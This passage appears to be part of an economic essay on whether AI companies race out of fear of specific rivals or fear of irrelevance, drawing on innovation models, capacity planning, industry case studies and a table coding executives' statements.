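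Gilbert and Newbery's model differs from that argument mainly in what happens to a monopolist that does nothing. It would lose its monopoly to a newcomer, so it bids more for the invention.

They fit into one sum. Let *p* be the chance that somebody else will introduce the new product anyway. If the established company also introduces it, the company earns 60 in the shared market, and if it stays out it earns nothing. Its gain from innovating is 20 if nobody else does and 60 if somebody does, or on average

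20(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 20 + 40*p*.

When *p* is zero, this is Arrow's case. Suppose instead that there is one possible entrant, with an even chance of success. The established company gains 40 by innovating, but only 20 if that entrant gives up. With six possible entrants, each with an independent even chance, at least one succeeds 98 percent of the time and the gain is 59.4. If one of the six gives up, the gain is still 58.8. A company facing six possible entrants therefore has almost the same reason to hurry whatever any one of them does, and less reason to watch each one closely than if it faced only one.

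Google's behavior in search has fit both arguments, at different times. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but the company did not offer the public a general chatbot to rival ChatGPT until 2023. Arrow's argument probably explains only part of this delay. A chatbot's answers would replace a very profitable page of advertising, but Google also worried about false answers. Once OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot. Microsoft, which had only a small share of search to lose, put one into its Bing search engine a few weeks before Google's release.

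The replacement effect was weak for Microsoft Office at first. Gilbert notes that a company selling both an old and a new product can sometimes earn more by offering customers a choice. Microsoft sold its AI assistant as a paid add-on to Office, so both arguments predict that it would adopt AI early. Their predictions differ if AI agents start to do office work by themselves, because Microsoft charges for Office by the user and a customer with fewer office workers needs fewer licences. Arrow's argument then predicts that Microsoft would hold such agents back, while Gilbert and Newbery's predicts that it would sell them before others did.

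An established company might also avoid the race by buying what it needs. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) argues that a monopolist no longer rushes to invent if the winner can sell the patent. A newcomer that is better at research wins the race and can then make a deal with the monopolist. Microsoft did something like this when it built its assistants on OpenAI's models. A company that needs only a minimum capability could rent it, and would then have no reason to train a frontier model.

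A company that rents its platform risks having the supplier change the terms. In Estrada (2025), *Corporate giants ramp up AI spending amid persistent ‘FOMO’*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans explains AI spending this way. Companies don't want to stay out and then have others "dictate how you could do business", which he says happened to Meta in the last platform shift. Meta had no phone operating system of its own, and in 2022 its finance chief estimated that Apple's privacy rules for iPhone apps would reduce its sales that year by about $10 billion. That was roughly 8 percent of Meta's 2021 revenue, a serious loss but far too small to make the company irrelevant.

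### Building for more demand than one expects

Even a company that has decided to take part must choose how much computing capacity to order before it knows how much it will need. Operations researchers study such choices through the newsvendor problem, in which a vendor orders newspapers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Each sale missed for lack of papers costs the vendor *C*<sub>u</sub>, the lost profit, and each unsold paper costs *C*<sub>o</sub>, the money spent on it.

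Consider adding one more paper to the order. Let *F* be the chance that demand is no larger than the order already is. The extra paper then stays unsold with probability *F* and sells with probability 1 − *F*. It is worth ordering as long as *C*<sub>u</sub>(1 − *F*) is larger than *C*<sub>o</sub>*F*. The newsvendor should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

*F* = *C*<sub>u</sub> / (*C*<sub>u</sub> + *C*<sub>o</sub>).

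If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, *F* is three-quarters. The newsvendor orders enough to meet demand on three days out of four, and usually has papers left over. A company that follows this rule builds for the 75th percentile of its demand forecast. It will probably end up with idle data centres, but that would not show that it had made a mistake.

How much extra capacity this means depends on the forecast. The table compares two forecasts that both have a midpoint of 100. In one, demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. The other has a long upper tail, which is more realistic for a business that might grow either twofold or tenfold. (It is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in the logarithm.)

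| Cost of a shortage relative to a surplus | Percentile to build for | Capacity if demand is between 50 and 150 | Capacity if demand has a long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 25th | 75 | 62 |
| Equal | 50th | 100 | 100 |
| 3 times | 75th | 125 | 160 |
| 9 times | 90th | 140 | 245 |
| 99 times | 99th | 149 | 510 |

The formula doesn't include rivals, so it is a natural way to express fear of irrelevance. Executives at several large AI companies have defended their budgets with this kind of argument. Rivals can still affect the forecast, though. If OpenAI paused for a year, some of its customters might move to Google, and under the formula Google should then build more.

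The rule also suggests that this fear influences platform companies, which can rent out spare capacity, more than model companies such as Anthropic, which could go bankrupt if they had a large surplus. That puts Anthropic nearer the top of the table, even if it worries about losing its place in the market as much as Amazon does.

If several companies follow the rule, the industry can overbuild by a wide margin. Suppose four companies each expect demand between 50 and 150 and each build 125. If their demands vary independently, total demand exceeds their total capacity of 500 only one time in 24. In a platform shift, their demands would probably rise and fall together, which raises the chance of a shortage, up to one in four if they move in step.

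The problem with this calculation is that someone has to guess *C*<sub>u</sub>. A newsvendor learns the cost of a lost sale within a week, but nobody can observe what it would cost Alphabet to miss a platform shift that may not happen, so an executive who wants to spend more can always assume a larger loss. If the forecast has a long tail, a large enough assumed loss can justify any amount of capacity.

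A company can put limits on the guess. It can't lose more than it is worth, and it should count only the part of the loss that the extra capacity would prevent. If missing the shift would cost 1,000 and another data centre lowers the chance of missing it by one percentage point, the data centre is worth 10 for this purpose. It may be worth nothing if the company is late for a reason other than capacity, such as a poor product. The newsvendor orders only once a day, but a company that can add capacity in stages should order less at first and wait to see what customers do.

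### Microsoft and the smartphone

Microsoft missed the last platform shift, to smartphones, and its history gives some idea of how much a company can lose that way. It had been selling software for pocket computers and phones for years when Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, and about 12 percent of the smartphones sold that year ran Windows Mobile. Steve Ballmer, its chief executive, said at the time that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share.

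Windows Mobile imitated a desktop computer, with small menus that people often worked with a stylus. Microsoft started again with Windows Phone, which went on sale in late 2010. Reviewers liked it. But the iPhone already had hundreds of thousands of apps, and phone makers could use Google's Android for free, while Microsoft charged for each copy. Developers didn't want to write apps for a system with few users, and customers didn't want a phone with few apps. Windows Phone never got much beyond 3 percent of worldwide smartphone sales in any year.

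Microsoft then tried to regain its place in the phone market by spending more. It formed an alliance with Nokia in 2011 and bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 for more than $7 billion. The next year it wrote off $7.6 billion and cut most of its phone operations. More spending in 2008 might have helped, but by 2014 Microsoft could not buy the apps and users it lacked.

It's hard to say which competitor shut Microsoft out. Apple did much to determine when the shift happened, and a company watching its rivals closely would have been right to fear Apple in 2007. But by 2010 developers and phone makers had two good systems to choose from, so Microsoft would still have been too late if either Apple or Google had stopped work for a year.

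Google's decisions in the same years show fear of irrelevance more clearly. It bought Android in 2005, and Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive, later testified in court that the company had been worried about Microsoft's success in mobile software. By 2010 a Google executive was telling developers that without Android they would have faced a future controlled by one man and one company, meaning Steve Jobs and Apple. The rival Google feared most had changed, but it was still building Android because it needed a way to reach people on phones that no other company could close.

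The cost to Microsoft depends on the comparison. Bill Gates said in 2019 that failing to build what became Android was his greatest mistake, and valued the lost opportunity at $400 billion. Yet Microsoft's revenue grew from $51 billion in its 2007 financial year to $94 billion in 2015, and phones contributed less than a tenth of the 2015 figure. People kept using Office and Windows at work, and Microsoft built a large cloud business and started selling Office on Apple's tablets. Nokia fared far worse. It sold about half the world's smartphones in 2007 but no longer made phones seven years later, although it survived as a supplier of network equipment.

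Executives at Alphabet or Microsoft may think of Nokia when they think about AI. The comparison fits if AI assistants will replace their company's main product, as touchscreen phones replaced Nokia's, but not if assistants will open a large new market beside it.

### How often newcomers displace established companies

Individual cases like these can't show how likely the loss is. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tried to check Christensen's theory more systematically in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took all 77 examples from two of Christensen's books, the second written with Michael Raynor, and surveyed or interviewed 79 experts on the industries involved.

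The experts answered questions about their own industry, such as whether its leading firms had been improving their products and whether those firms later floundered. The interviewers didn't mention disruption until the end, so as not to influence the answers. In telephone interviews they explained that floundering could mean losing significant market share. If two experts disagreed about a case, King and Baatartogtokh counted it in the theory's favour. These are the results:

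| Element of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Established companies could have responded but didn't do so effectively | 47 |
| Established companies floundered | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

King and Baatartogtokh conclude that the theory is useful as a warning but predicts little. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) calls their version of the theory "very literal" and recommends more caution about the result. The total of 7 is a harsh measure, since it can't exceed the 17 cases in which products went beyond customers' needs. The total also matters little for fear of irrelevance, because losing a market hurts a company whether or not its products had exceeded those needs.

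Established companies floundered in 48 of the 77 cases, or 62 percent. Christensen and Raynor had chosen these cases as examples of disruption, so the share is probably much lower among all companies that meet a new technology. In the other 29 cases, some established companies used the new technology themselves, and others went on serving different customers.

According to the experts, established companies faced a "gold rush" of newcomers in at least 30 percent of the cases. The established companies tried new ideas just as readily, but with so many newcomers, one of them was likely to find the best idea first. A company in this position has good reason to fear irrelevance, because it can't know which newcomer to watch. In at least 40 percent of the cases, changing conditions gave large companies a greater advantage, so only a few could survive. This should reassure the hyperscalers more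 than it reassures their smaller competitors.

Christensen's supporters rejected the test. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objects that the theory has more than four elements, that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries, and that more than 40 articles had already tested the theory. Christensen had argued earlier that statistical measures are too blunt for the theory and that detailed case studies support it. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) complain that people widely misunderstand and often misapply its core ideas.

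Christensen and colleagues also offer evidence that the theory can predict outcomes. Forecasts that Christensen and others published in 2004 were consistent with events in four of six industries. Raynor used the theory to classify 48 ventures that Intel had funded, without knowing what had become of them, and his classifications helped to predict which would survive. Business students also got better at picking the survivors after basic instruction in the theory. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is limited, because the sample was small and a venture's survival is only a rough sign of disruption. Picking good ventures is also a different task from estimating how often large companies lose their markets.

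Broader figures suggest that large companies are fairly durable. Kiedaisch cites a finding that the 200 firms with the largest research budgets in 1976 accounted for more than half of the research spending of the top 200 in 2003. He also cites a review of 33 studies on whether innovative firms stay innovative; 25 found high persistence and 2 found low. These numbers may understate the danger, because a firm can keep a large research budget while its products lose ground. Even so, they make it hard to assume by default that a platform shift is very likely to ruin a company such as Alphabet or Microsoft.

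Staying in the market may also be worth less than executives expect. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later article on the same 77 cases, objects that Christensen's advice to fight newcomers for market share ignores the costs and benefits of winning. King and Baatartogtokh give the example of Fujifilm, which prospered after the end of photographic film by using its knowledge of chemistry to make coatings and cosmetics. Many people believe that digital cameras saved Fujifilm while Kodak moved too slowly, but Fujifilm's cameras barely covered their operating costs. If cheap open models leave little profit in AI assistants, a company could reach the minimum capability in time and still earn less than it spent to get there.

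## How the two fears can be told apart

Two companies can double their AI budgets in the same year for different reasons. One has seen a competitor catching up, and the other expects its customers to move to AI assistants no matter who makes them. The spending looks the same in their financial accounts, so telling the two fears apart requires working out what each company would have done if its competitors had behaved differently, which economists call a counterfactual.

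### Three tests

One test is to freeze a single rival and leave everything else as it was, as in the earlier example where OpenAI stops training better models for a year. Alphabet carries on much as before if it fears irrelevance, and slows down if it fears OpenAI, though perhaps not until it has caught up. (If it was so far behind that it had nearly given up, it may speed up first, because a leader that stands still is easier to catch.)

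Now suppose that OpenAI and its products disappear while the other developers remain. Unlike freezing OpenAI, this leaves its customers needing another supplier, so Alphabet may build more data centres to serve them even if it feels less pressure to improve its models. The pace of model improvement is therefore a better guide here than spending. Alphabet would slow down if it feared OpenAI in particular, unless another competitor were just as close, but it would hardly change course if it feared irrelevance.

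Finally, suppose every other developer disappeared. We would expect Alphabet to slow down whichever fear was driving it, because nobody could beat it and its search users would have no assistant to switch to until Alphabet built one. This case can't tell the two fears apart, but it does separate them from motives that don't depend on competition, such as the profit from a better product.

Take again the established company that gains 20 by introducing a new product if nobody else does, and 60 if somebody does. Each possible entrant has an independent even chance of success. The company's average gain from innovating is then:

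| | One possible entrant | Six possible entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 40 | 59.4 |
| One entrant gives up | 20 | 58.8 |
| All entrants give up | 20 | 20 |

These entrants have nothing on sale yet, so freezing one has the same effect as removing it. The 20 in the bottom row is ordinary profit, which would remain even without fear.

The tests are easy to misapply. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause that all his competitors joined. His answer fits either fear, because such a pause would remove all the competition at once. A question about a pause by OpenAI alone would have better distinguished the two.

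Anthropic has put a counterfactual of this kind in writing. Its safety policy used to commit it to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that under the February 2026 version, such pauses no longer apply if the company believes it does not lead its competitors. If only one competitor were ahead and it froze, Anthropic could overtake it and the commitment would apply again. If three were ahead, a freeze by one of them would make no difference. Whether the rule makes Anthropic respond to a single rival can therefore change from one year to the next.

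Each test also has to specify whether the other competitors are allowed to react. If a pause at OpenAI led Anthropic and Meta to pause too, as the argument in *Against racing to AGI* suggests it would, Alphabet might slow down even if it hadn't feared OpenAI in particular. The result is clear only if the others carry on as before, which they might not do in a real pause.

It is also hard to tell from a race what the racers would do if it eased. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that start with equal levels of safety. When risk is in a middle range, they face something close to an assurance game, so they may race forever even though pacing is also an equilibrium.

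### Is irrelevance only fear of rivals in general?

A sceptic could object that there is only one fear here. The argument runs as follows:

1. A platform shift harms a company only if customers leave its products for something new.
2. Customers can leave only for a product that somebody makes.
3. If the company doesn't make that product, another company does, and that company is a rival.
4. So whatever the company would lose in a platform shift, it would lose to rivals.
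5. So fear of irrelevance is fear of rivals, taken all together.

The first premise is nearly right, but a company can also suffer while keeping its customers if it reaches them through another company's platform and that company changes the terms, as Apple did to Meta.

The second premise is true, but it doesn't follow that the maker has to keep doing anything. If a Chinese developer closed tomorrow, people could keep running the open models it had already released. A software company that feared losing customers to those models would have just as much to fear, at least until the models went out of date.

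The third premise is weaker. The company that makes the new product may be a partner, as OpenAI was when Microsoft built its assistants on OpenAI's models. Customers may even make the product themselves. A small firm that uses a general-purpose model to write its own accounting software stops paying for the old program, although no competitor has sold it a replacement.

Most of what a company might lose would still go to rivals of some kind, so the sceptic can repair the argument up to the fourth line. The problem is the last step, because a company can be sure of losing its market to somebody even when no single rival's restraint would save it. In the example with six entrants, competition adds 39.4 to the gain from innovating. If five of the six give up, competition still adds 20, or about half. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that more causes are present than are needed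 to produce the effect.

The sceptic's argument therefore holds if all rivals are removed, but not if only one is. For policy, the question is whether restraint by any single competitor would change the company's decision. If it would, two companies can help each other by making a deal. Otherwise such a deal changes little, even if every threat to them comes from some company.

This reply makes the distinction a matter of degree. When an entrant gives up, the gain from innovating falls by 20 if it was the only entrant, by 10 if there were two, by 5 if there were three and by 0.6 if there were six. Any sharp line between the two fears would be arbitrary, and one can turn into the other if an industry shrinks to a few companies. These figures also hold only if each entrant succeeds or fails independently. If the new technology works either for everybody or for nobody, the gain is 40 with either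 six entrants or five, so one competitor's restraint makes no difference.

### A sole AI company

In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay quoted by Willison (2024), David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, asks how fast you would build data centres if you controlled the only AI company in the world and knew for certain that AI would be as transformational as the internet.

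Cahn answers that you would take your time. You would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performed and change your designs if necessary. You would build power plants in the right places and put data centres near fibre-optic cables. You wouldn't commit to several years of spending at once, because better chips and models could soon make the buildings outdated. Someone can therefore believe in AI completely and still think companies are building too fast.

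The conclusion seems plausible, but it depends on how much a year's delay would cost. Suppose a data centre costs 100 now and will cost 80 next year. Ignoring interest, a company with no rivals should build now only if it would earn more than 20 in the first year. Anyone as certain about AI as Cahn's imaginary owner might well expect to earn more than that. Competition lowers the threshold. If waiting would also let a rival take customers or land worth 15, the company should build now if it expects to earn more than 5.

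Even if Cahn is right, the experiment can't show which fear makes companies hurry, and his account of the real market contains both. He describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as caught in an escalation, each responding to the others' moves, which is fear of rivals. He also writes that the cloud companies see AI as a threat and can't risk waiting to see how it develops, which is closer to fear of irrelevance. He thinks smaller companies are desperate because the largest ones may buy up the land, generators and cooling systems. A small company in that position has to hurry no matter which large company is buying.

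Cahn invests for Sequoia, which backs startups, and he calls this spending "effectively a subsidy" for startups, which can expect cheaper computing. This gives him a reason to present overbuilding as useful, but it doesn't obviously bias his answer about the sole company. The bigger weakness is that his answer rests on intuition, and Intel's history gives some reason to doubt it.

### How far a rival's progress can push the frontier

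Fudenberg and Koh model a race under the risk of disaster and show how one could put a limit on how much of the racing is due to a rival. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A disaster would permanently end all profits. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped, though both can keep selling what they have built.

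A firm that goes on developing raises its future profits by some percentage a year and risks losing them all at a rate equal to the hazard. It should stop when the hazard catches up with the percentage. If it can see at once when its rival stops, the frontier in any equilibrium lies between two points:

- The lower one is where a firm would stop if its rival had not developed anything.
- The upper one is where a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and it took the rival's technology as frozen.

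The upper limit holds because at that point each firm would rather stop than go on alone, so either can stop, knowing that the other will see it and do the same. The lower limit holds because the last firm still developing has a rival at some level of development, and in this model a more advanced rival never makes further progress less attractive in percentage terms.

Suppose the firms divide a fixed market. If their technology levels are *A* and *B*, the first firm's share is

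*e*<sup>0.4*A*</sup> / (*e*<sup>0.4*A*</sup> + *e*<sup>0.4*B*</sup>).

Its share then grows at a rate of 0.4 times the share it doesn't have yet. Let the hazard be 0.02*t* a year at technology level *t*, where *t* counts years of development. When the firms are level, each has half the market, so profit grows at a rate of 0.2 and the upper limit is where 0.2 = 0.02*t*, at *t* = 10. Against an undeveloped rival, the firm stops where

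0.4 / (1 + *e*<sup>0.4*t*</sup>) = 0.02*t*,

which is at about *t* = 3.7. By then it has 81 percent of the market and little left to gain. The rival's progress can therefore explain at most 6.3 of the 10 years, or 63 percent. If the slope is 0.8 instead of 0.4, so that the market responds more sharply to quality, the limits are 3.1 and 20 and the figure rises to about 85 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh describe the firm at the lower limit as a monopolist, but an undeveloped rival isn't the same as no rival, because it has half the market when both firms start. With no rival, the firm would own the whole fixed market from the beginning and would have no reason to take any risk. The results change if better technology also makes the market grow. The table gives the level at which a firm would stop in each case:

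| Growth of the market per year of development | No rival | Undeveloped rival | Level rival, taken as frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 10% | 5 | 6.4 | 15 |

In the lower row, the rival's progress explains at most 57 percent of the distance, and the rival's existence explains at most 67 percent. The remaining third is the profit a company with no competition would expect.

For some kinds of competition, the two limits coincide. Suppose profit is exp(*aA* − *bB*). A firm's progress then raises its profit at the rate *a*, however advanced its rival is. With *a* = 0.2 and the same hazard, the firm stops at 10 whether its rival is undeveloped or equally advanced. The rival's level doesn't affect how far the firm goes, but if *b* is 0.1, a rival at level 10 reduces the firm's profit by 63 percent. An executive could therefore complain sincerely about a competitor that had no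 effect on the company's pace.

A deal could help even here. If both firms could commit to stopping together, they would stop where the hazard equals *a* − *b*, at 5 instead of 10. Neither would stop at 5 alone, because its rival would still go on to 10. Freezing a rival therefore shows whether the rival's progress drives a company's decision, but even a company whose decision doesn't depend on that progress may gain from a binding agreement.

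The exact percentages depend on formulas that nobody has estimated for AI. The frontier can also go past the upper limit unless each firm quickly sees that the other has stopped and trusts it to act rationally. The model has only two firms, so there is no other supplier to keep a platform shift going when one of them stops.

### Evidence from chips and hard disks

Two studies used industry records to estimate such counterfactuals. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) asked what Intel would have done without AMD, its only serious competitor in PC processors. The two companies sold 95 percent of these chips.

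Goettler and Gordon's data cover the 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004 and include the chips' prices, speeds, production costs and market shares, and each company's research spending. In their model, each company sets prices and invests in research every quarter, and investing more makes an improvement more likely. Customers decide whether to keep their old computer or buy a new one. Goettler and Gordon chose the values for customers' tastes and companies' research ability that made the simulated industry most like the real one. Then they ran the simulation again without AMD.

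| Simulated market | Improvements per quarter | Research spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $830 million |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | $1,672 million |

Without AMD, chips would have improved 4.2 percent faster. They would also have cost about 50 percent more, and customers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year. The industry would have spent twice as much on research for that small gain in pace, so spending is a poor measure of pace in this example.

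Without a rival, Intel would still have innovated quickly because chips last for years. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so a monopolist would have had to compete with the chips it had already sold. It could also have charged a high price for each improvement. But in the simulations, Intel alone innovates less than the two companies do if new customers arrive fast enough, or if buyers care a great deal about quality and little about price.

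AI customers mostly pay by the month or by usage. An AI company with no rivals could keep collecting that money without persuading anyone to upgrade, and it would have many first-time customers to win. So Cahn's guess may be right about AI, though it would have been wrong about Intel.

Goettler and Gordon also simulated a market with two identical copies of Intel that could not learn from each other's innovations. One eventually fell so far behind that it stopped doing research but kept selling chips, much like a frozen rival. The leader then slowed down and innovated less than a monopolist would, because the laggard no longer threatened it but still held prices down. Freezing a rival and removing it can thus have opposite effects on how much the leader innovates.

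The chip industry had only two important companies, so removing one rival left a company with none. There were more hard disk makers. Igami (2013) studied their move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disks between 1981 and 1998 in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, using an annual trade report that covered every manufacturer. This was a small platform shift, and companies that made only the older disks had disappeared by the end of the century.

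Igami first estimated how readily customers would substitute one size for the other. From this and the production costs he calculated each company's profit for any number of competitors, and then found the costs of innovation that best explained when companies had actually switched. New companies generally switched earlier than established ones. To measure the gap, he compared the shares of each group that had switched by a given year, and averaged the difference over the first half of the period. Then he switched off one motive or advantage at a time:

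| What Igami switched off | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.32 |
| Established companies' worry about their old product's sales | 5.27 |
| Preemption | 16.45 |
| Established companies' lower cost of innovating | 51.73 |

The worry about old products, known as Arrow's replacement effect, accounts for about half of the gap. The published version of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017), which measures the effect in a real industry, puts the share at 57 percent or more.

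The result for preemption bears most directly on the two fears. To remove this motive, Igami had each company treat the industry's future as something it could not influence. Established companies still knew the old disks were on their way out, so they still faced pressure from the platform shift, but they no longer hurried to discourage others. Without preemption, they would have fallen about 6 percentage points further behind the newcomers. Preemption therefore mattered, but it was aimed at every other company, including those that had not yet entered, so it doesn't amount to fear of one identifiable rival.

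Igami's estimates also show companies behaving as if they had a limited time to switch. An established company's chance of switching in a given year peaked at 37 percent in 1988, just before demand for the new disks took off, and then fell to 1 percent. By then about a dozen companies were making the new disks, and it was no longer worth joining them.

In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (2016), Igami and Uetake study the same industry as it shrinks from a dozen companies to three over twenty years. They find a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation, so removing one company should make little difference on the flat part of the plateau and more where few companies remain. Their simulations suggest that regulators should block mergers once five or fewer companies are left. AI has more than five serious developers, counting the Chinese ones, which would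 put it on the flat part if the same pattern held, but one industry is weak evidence for that.

*Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* tests for preemption among American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957 without simulating a missing competitor. Small towns had room for few cinemas and large towns had room for many, so entering early could do little to change the eventual number in either. Preemption should therefore have mattered only in mid-sized towns, and early entry followed that pattern. The study estimates that preemption increased the number of early entrants in those towns by as much as 50 percent, without changing the eventual number of cinemas.

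AI doesn't have hundreds of separate local markets like these. A laboratory experiment could freeze a competitor at random, but the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had only two players, so freezing one would have left the other with no active competitor. The best way to tell the two fears apart would be to freeze one important rival while several others carry on, but none of this work does that.

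### Motives that resemble the two fears

Expected profit is the simplest alternative explanation. A company may build quickly because customers are already paying for everything it can supply. Such a company would keep building even if all its rivals vanished, probably faster for a while, because it would inherit their customers.

Herding is harder to recognise. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may ignore their own information and copy others' investments to protect their reputations. Suppose an executive who is wrong alone has an 80 percent chance of losing the job, and one who is wrong along with everyone else has a 20 percent chance. All the other companies are investing in AI, but this executive thinks the investment has only a 40 percent chance of paying off. If the executive invests, the chance of dismissal is 0.6 × 20 = 12 percent.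 If the executive stays out, it is 0.4 × 80 = 32 percent. The executive therefore invests, and would do so as long as the chance of success was above 20 percent.

Scharfstein and Stein argue that managers herd because able managers tend to have similar information, so a manager who agrees with others looks able. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in the same model would herd even without this similarity, except in degenerate cases. Managers may therefore herd for the sake of their reputations more often than the original paper implied.

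A herding executive can look like one who fears a rival, because both respond if a competitor cuts its budget. They behave differently when the competitor's progress and budget don't change together. If a fire destroyed OpenAI's newest data centre and OpenAI announced that it would spend as much as ever, an executive who feared OpenAI could ease off, while a herding executive would keep spending. If OpenAI found a way to make the same progress with half the money, the herding executive would feel free to spend less, while the fearful one would hurry.

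Companies can also copy each other for sound reasons, because a competitor's investment may reveal what that competitor knows. Suppose each company has a private forecast that is right 60 percent of the time, and two have invested because their forecasts were favourable. A third company with an unfavourable forecast should still see a 60 percent chance that investing is right, since its forecast cancels only one of the other two. It would respond to its competitors' decisions without fearing anything they might do.

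A sense of mission can make a developer hurry with or without competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the concern in OpenAI's Charter about development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A developer who wants AI to cure diseases as soon as possible would hurry even if alone in the field, but one who wants careful people to build it first would hurry only because of less careful competitors, and could slow down if they stopped. This second motive, which is the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium, counts here as fear of a rival, although the loss at stake isn't money.

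National rivalry counts as fear of rivals if the rival is a whole country. An American official who fears China would relax if all Chinese developers froze, but would take little comfort from a pause at Anthropic. It is less clear whether company executives share that fear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race is mostly among American companies, and that many prominent people who warn of Chinese dominance stand to benefit from the warning. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 finding by Ó hÉigeartaigh that neither public rhetoric nor public evidence about investment showed China pursuing a race to artificial general intelligence. That evidence is now more than a year old, and it concerns China's conduct rather than executives' beliefs. Executives could fear a race with China even if China isn't racing.

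A company that raises money by warning about China may not actually fear Chinese competition. If Chinese developers stopped making progress, a company without that fear would need a new argument for investors and officials, but its engineers would work as fast as before.

### A country that funds its own AI

A country of 40 million people might pay for its own language model even though it can't match the largest American and Chinese developers and doesn't expect to sell the model abroad. It is hard to say whether such a country fears irrelevance or its rivals.

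Fear of a rival doesn't explain the country's plans well. If OpenAI improves its models, the country's hospitals and offices can buy better ones, so a foreign company's progress mostly helps the country. Its plans would not change if OpenAI stopped improving its models, or if OpenAI disappeared while other foreign suppliers remained. In this respect the country behaves like a company that fears irrelevance, although it has no market position to lose. If every foreign supplier disappeared, the source of the country's worry would be gone, but it might spend more because it would have only its own AI.

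Such a country probably fears dependence. A foreign supplier could raise its prices or cut off access, perhaps on its government's orders. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an argument that open weights suit governments best because a vendor can't take them back. To test for this motive, one would guarantee the country's supply and leave all competitors as they are. A country that feared dependence would then lose interest in training its own model.

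No single developer's pause would reassure the country, but a promise from a single government might. If most of its suppliers are American, a credible commitment from Washington not to cut off the country's access could do more than restraint by any of the developers. The country therefore responds to a developer's slowdown as a company that fears irrelevance would, but responds to government negotiations like a company that fears a rival.

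Open models already provide part of such a guarantee. DSHR's Blog also quotes a report that one of them, DeepSeek-V4, came close to the best models at about a sixth of the cost of Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A country that wanted only a secure supply could download a model like this and spend its money on data centres to run it. The guarantee is incomplete because the developer might not release the next version and the country would still have to import chips. But a country that trains its own large model from scratch probably has other reasons as well. It may want a model that handles its language better, or jobs for its engineers. It may also fear a rival, such as a neighbour of about the same size that has started to build its own model.

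## What executives say, in public and in private

No one has tested motive by pausing one frontier developer to see what its competitors would do, so much of the argument rests on what executives say. Executives know their own reasons better than outsiders do, but they choose their words for an audience. An executive can talk about staying "relevant" while worrying about a single competitor, or name a competitor while worrying mainly about something else.

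### Fifteen statements

The table's last column codes each statement by whether the speaker names a competitor and what loss the speaker fears. The audience and what the speaker could gain by making the statement affect how much weight it deserves.

A statement counts as "rival" if the loss the speaker fears depends on how far a particular competitor gets, and as "irrelevance" if the speaker fears being late or shut out no matter who is ahead.

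| Date | Speaker and audience | Competitor named | Loss feared | Possible gain | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Sam Altman, email to Elon Musk | Google | Google builds advanced AI first | Musk's help with a new lab | Rival |
| Nov 2015 | Musk, email to OpenAI co-founders | Google, Facebook | Looking "hopeless" beside their budgets | A more impressive launch | Rival |
| Dec 2015 | Satya Nadella, message to Microsoft colleagues | Amazon | A prominent cloud customer | Faster action by his team | Rival |
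| Sept 2017 | Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, email to Musk and Altman | Google DeepMind | One person controls the most powerful AI | Limits on Musk's control of OpenAI | Rival |
| Dec 2018 | Musk, email to Altman | Google DeepMind | OpenAI has no influence on AI's future | More drastic action at OpenAI | Rival |
| June 2019 | Kevin Scott, email to Nadella and Bill Gates | Google | Microsoft stays years behind | Money for OpenAI and for infrastructure | Rival |
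| Apr 2022 | Nadella, email to executives | OpenAI, a partner | A supplier takes over the platform | Support for keeping expertise in-house | Both |
| Dec 2022 | Google's management, to staff | OpenAI | Chatbots replace search | Quick transfers of staff to AI | Both |
| July 2024 | Sundar Pichai, to stock analysts | None | Not being "at the front" of a transition | Acceptance of higher spending | Irrelevance |
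| July 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, open letter | Apple | Another company sets the terms for Meta | Developers for Meta's free models | Irrelevance |
| Sept 2025 | Zuckerberg, on a podcast | None | Being "out of position" | Acceptance of spending, new recruits | Irrelevance |
| Sept 2025 | Nadella, staff meeting | None | Microsoft's main businesses fade | Acceptance of unpopular changes | Irrelevance |
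| Dec 2025 | Altman, memo to staff | Google | ChatGPT loses its lead | Concentrated effort | Rival |
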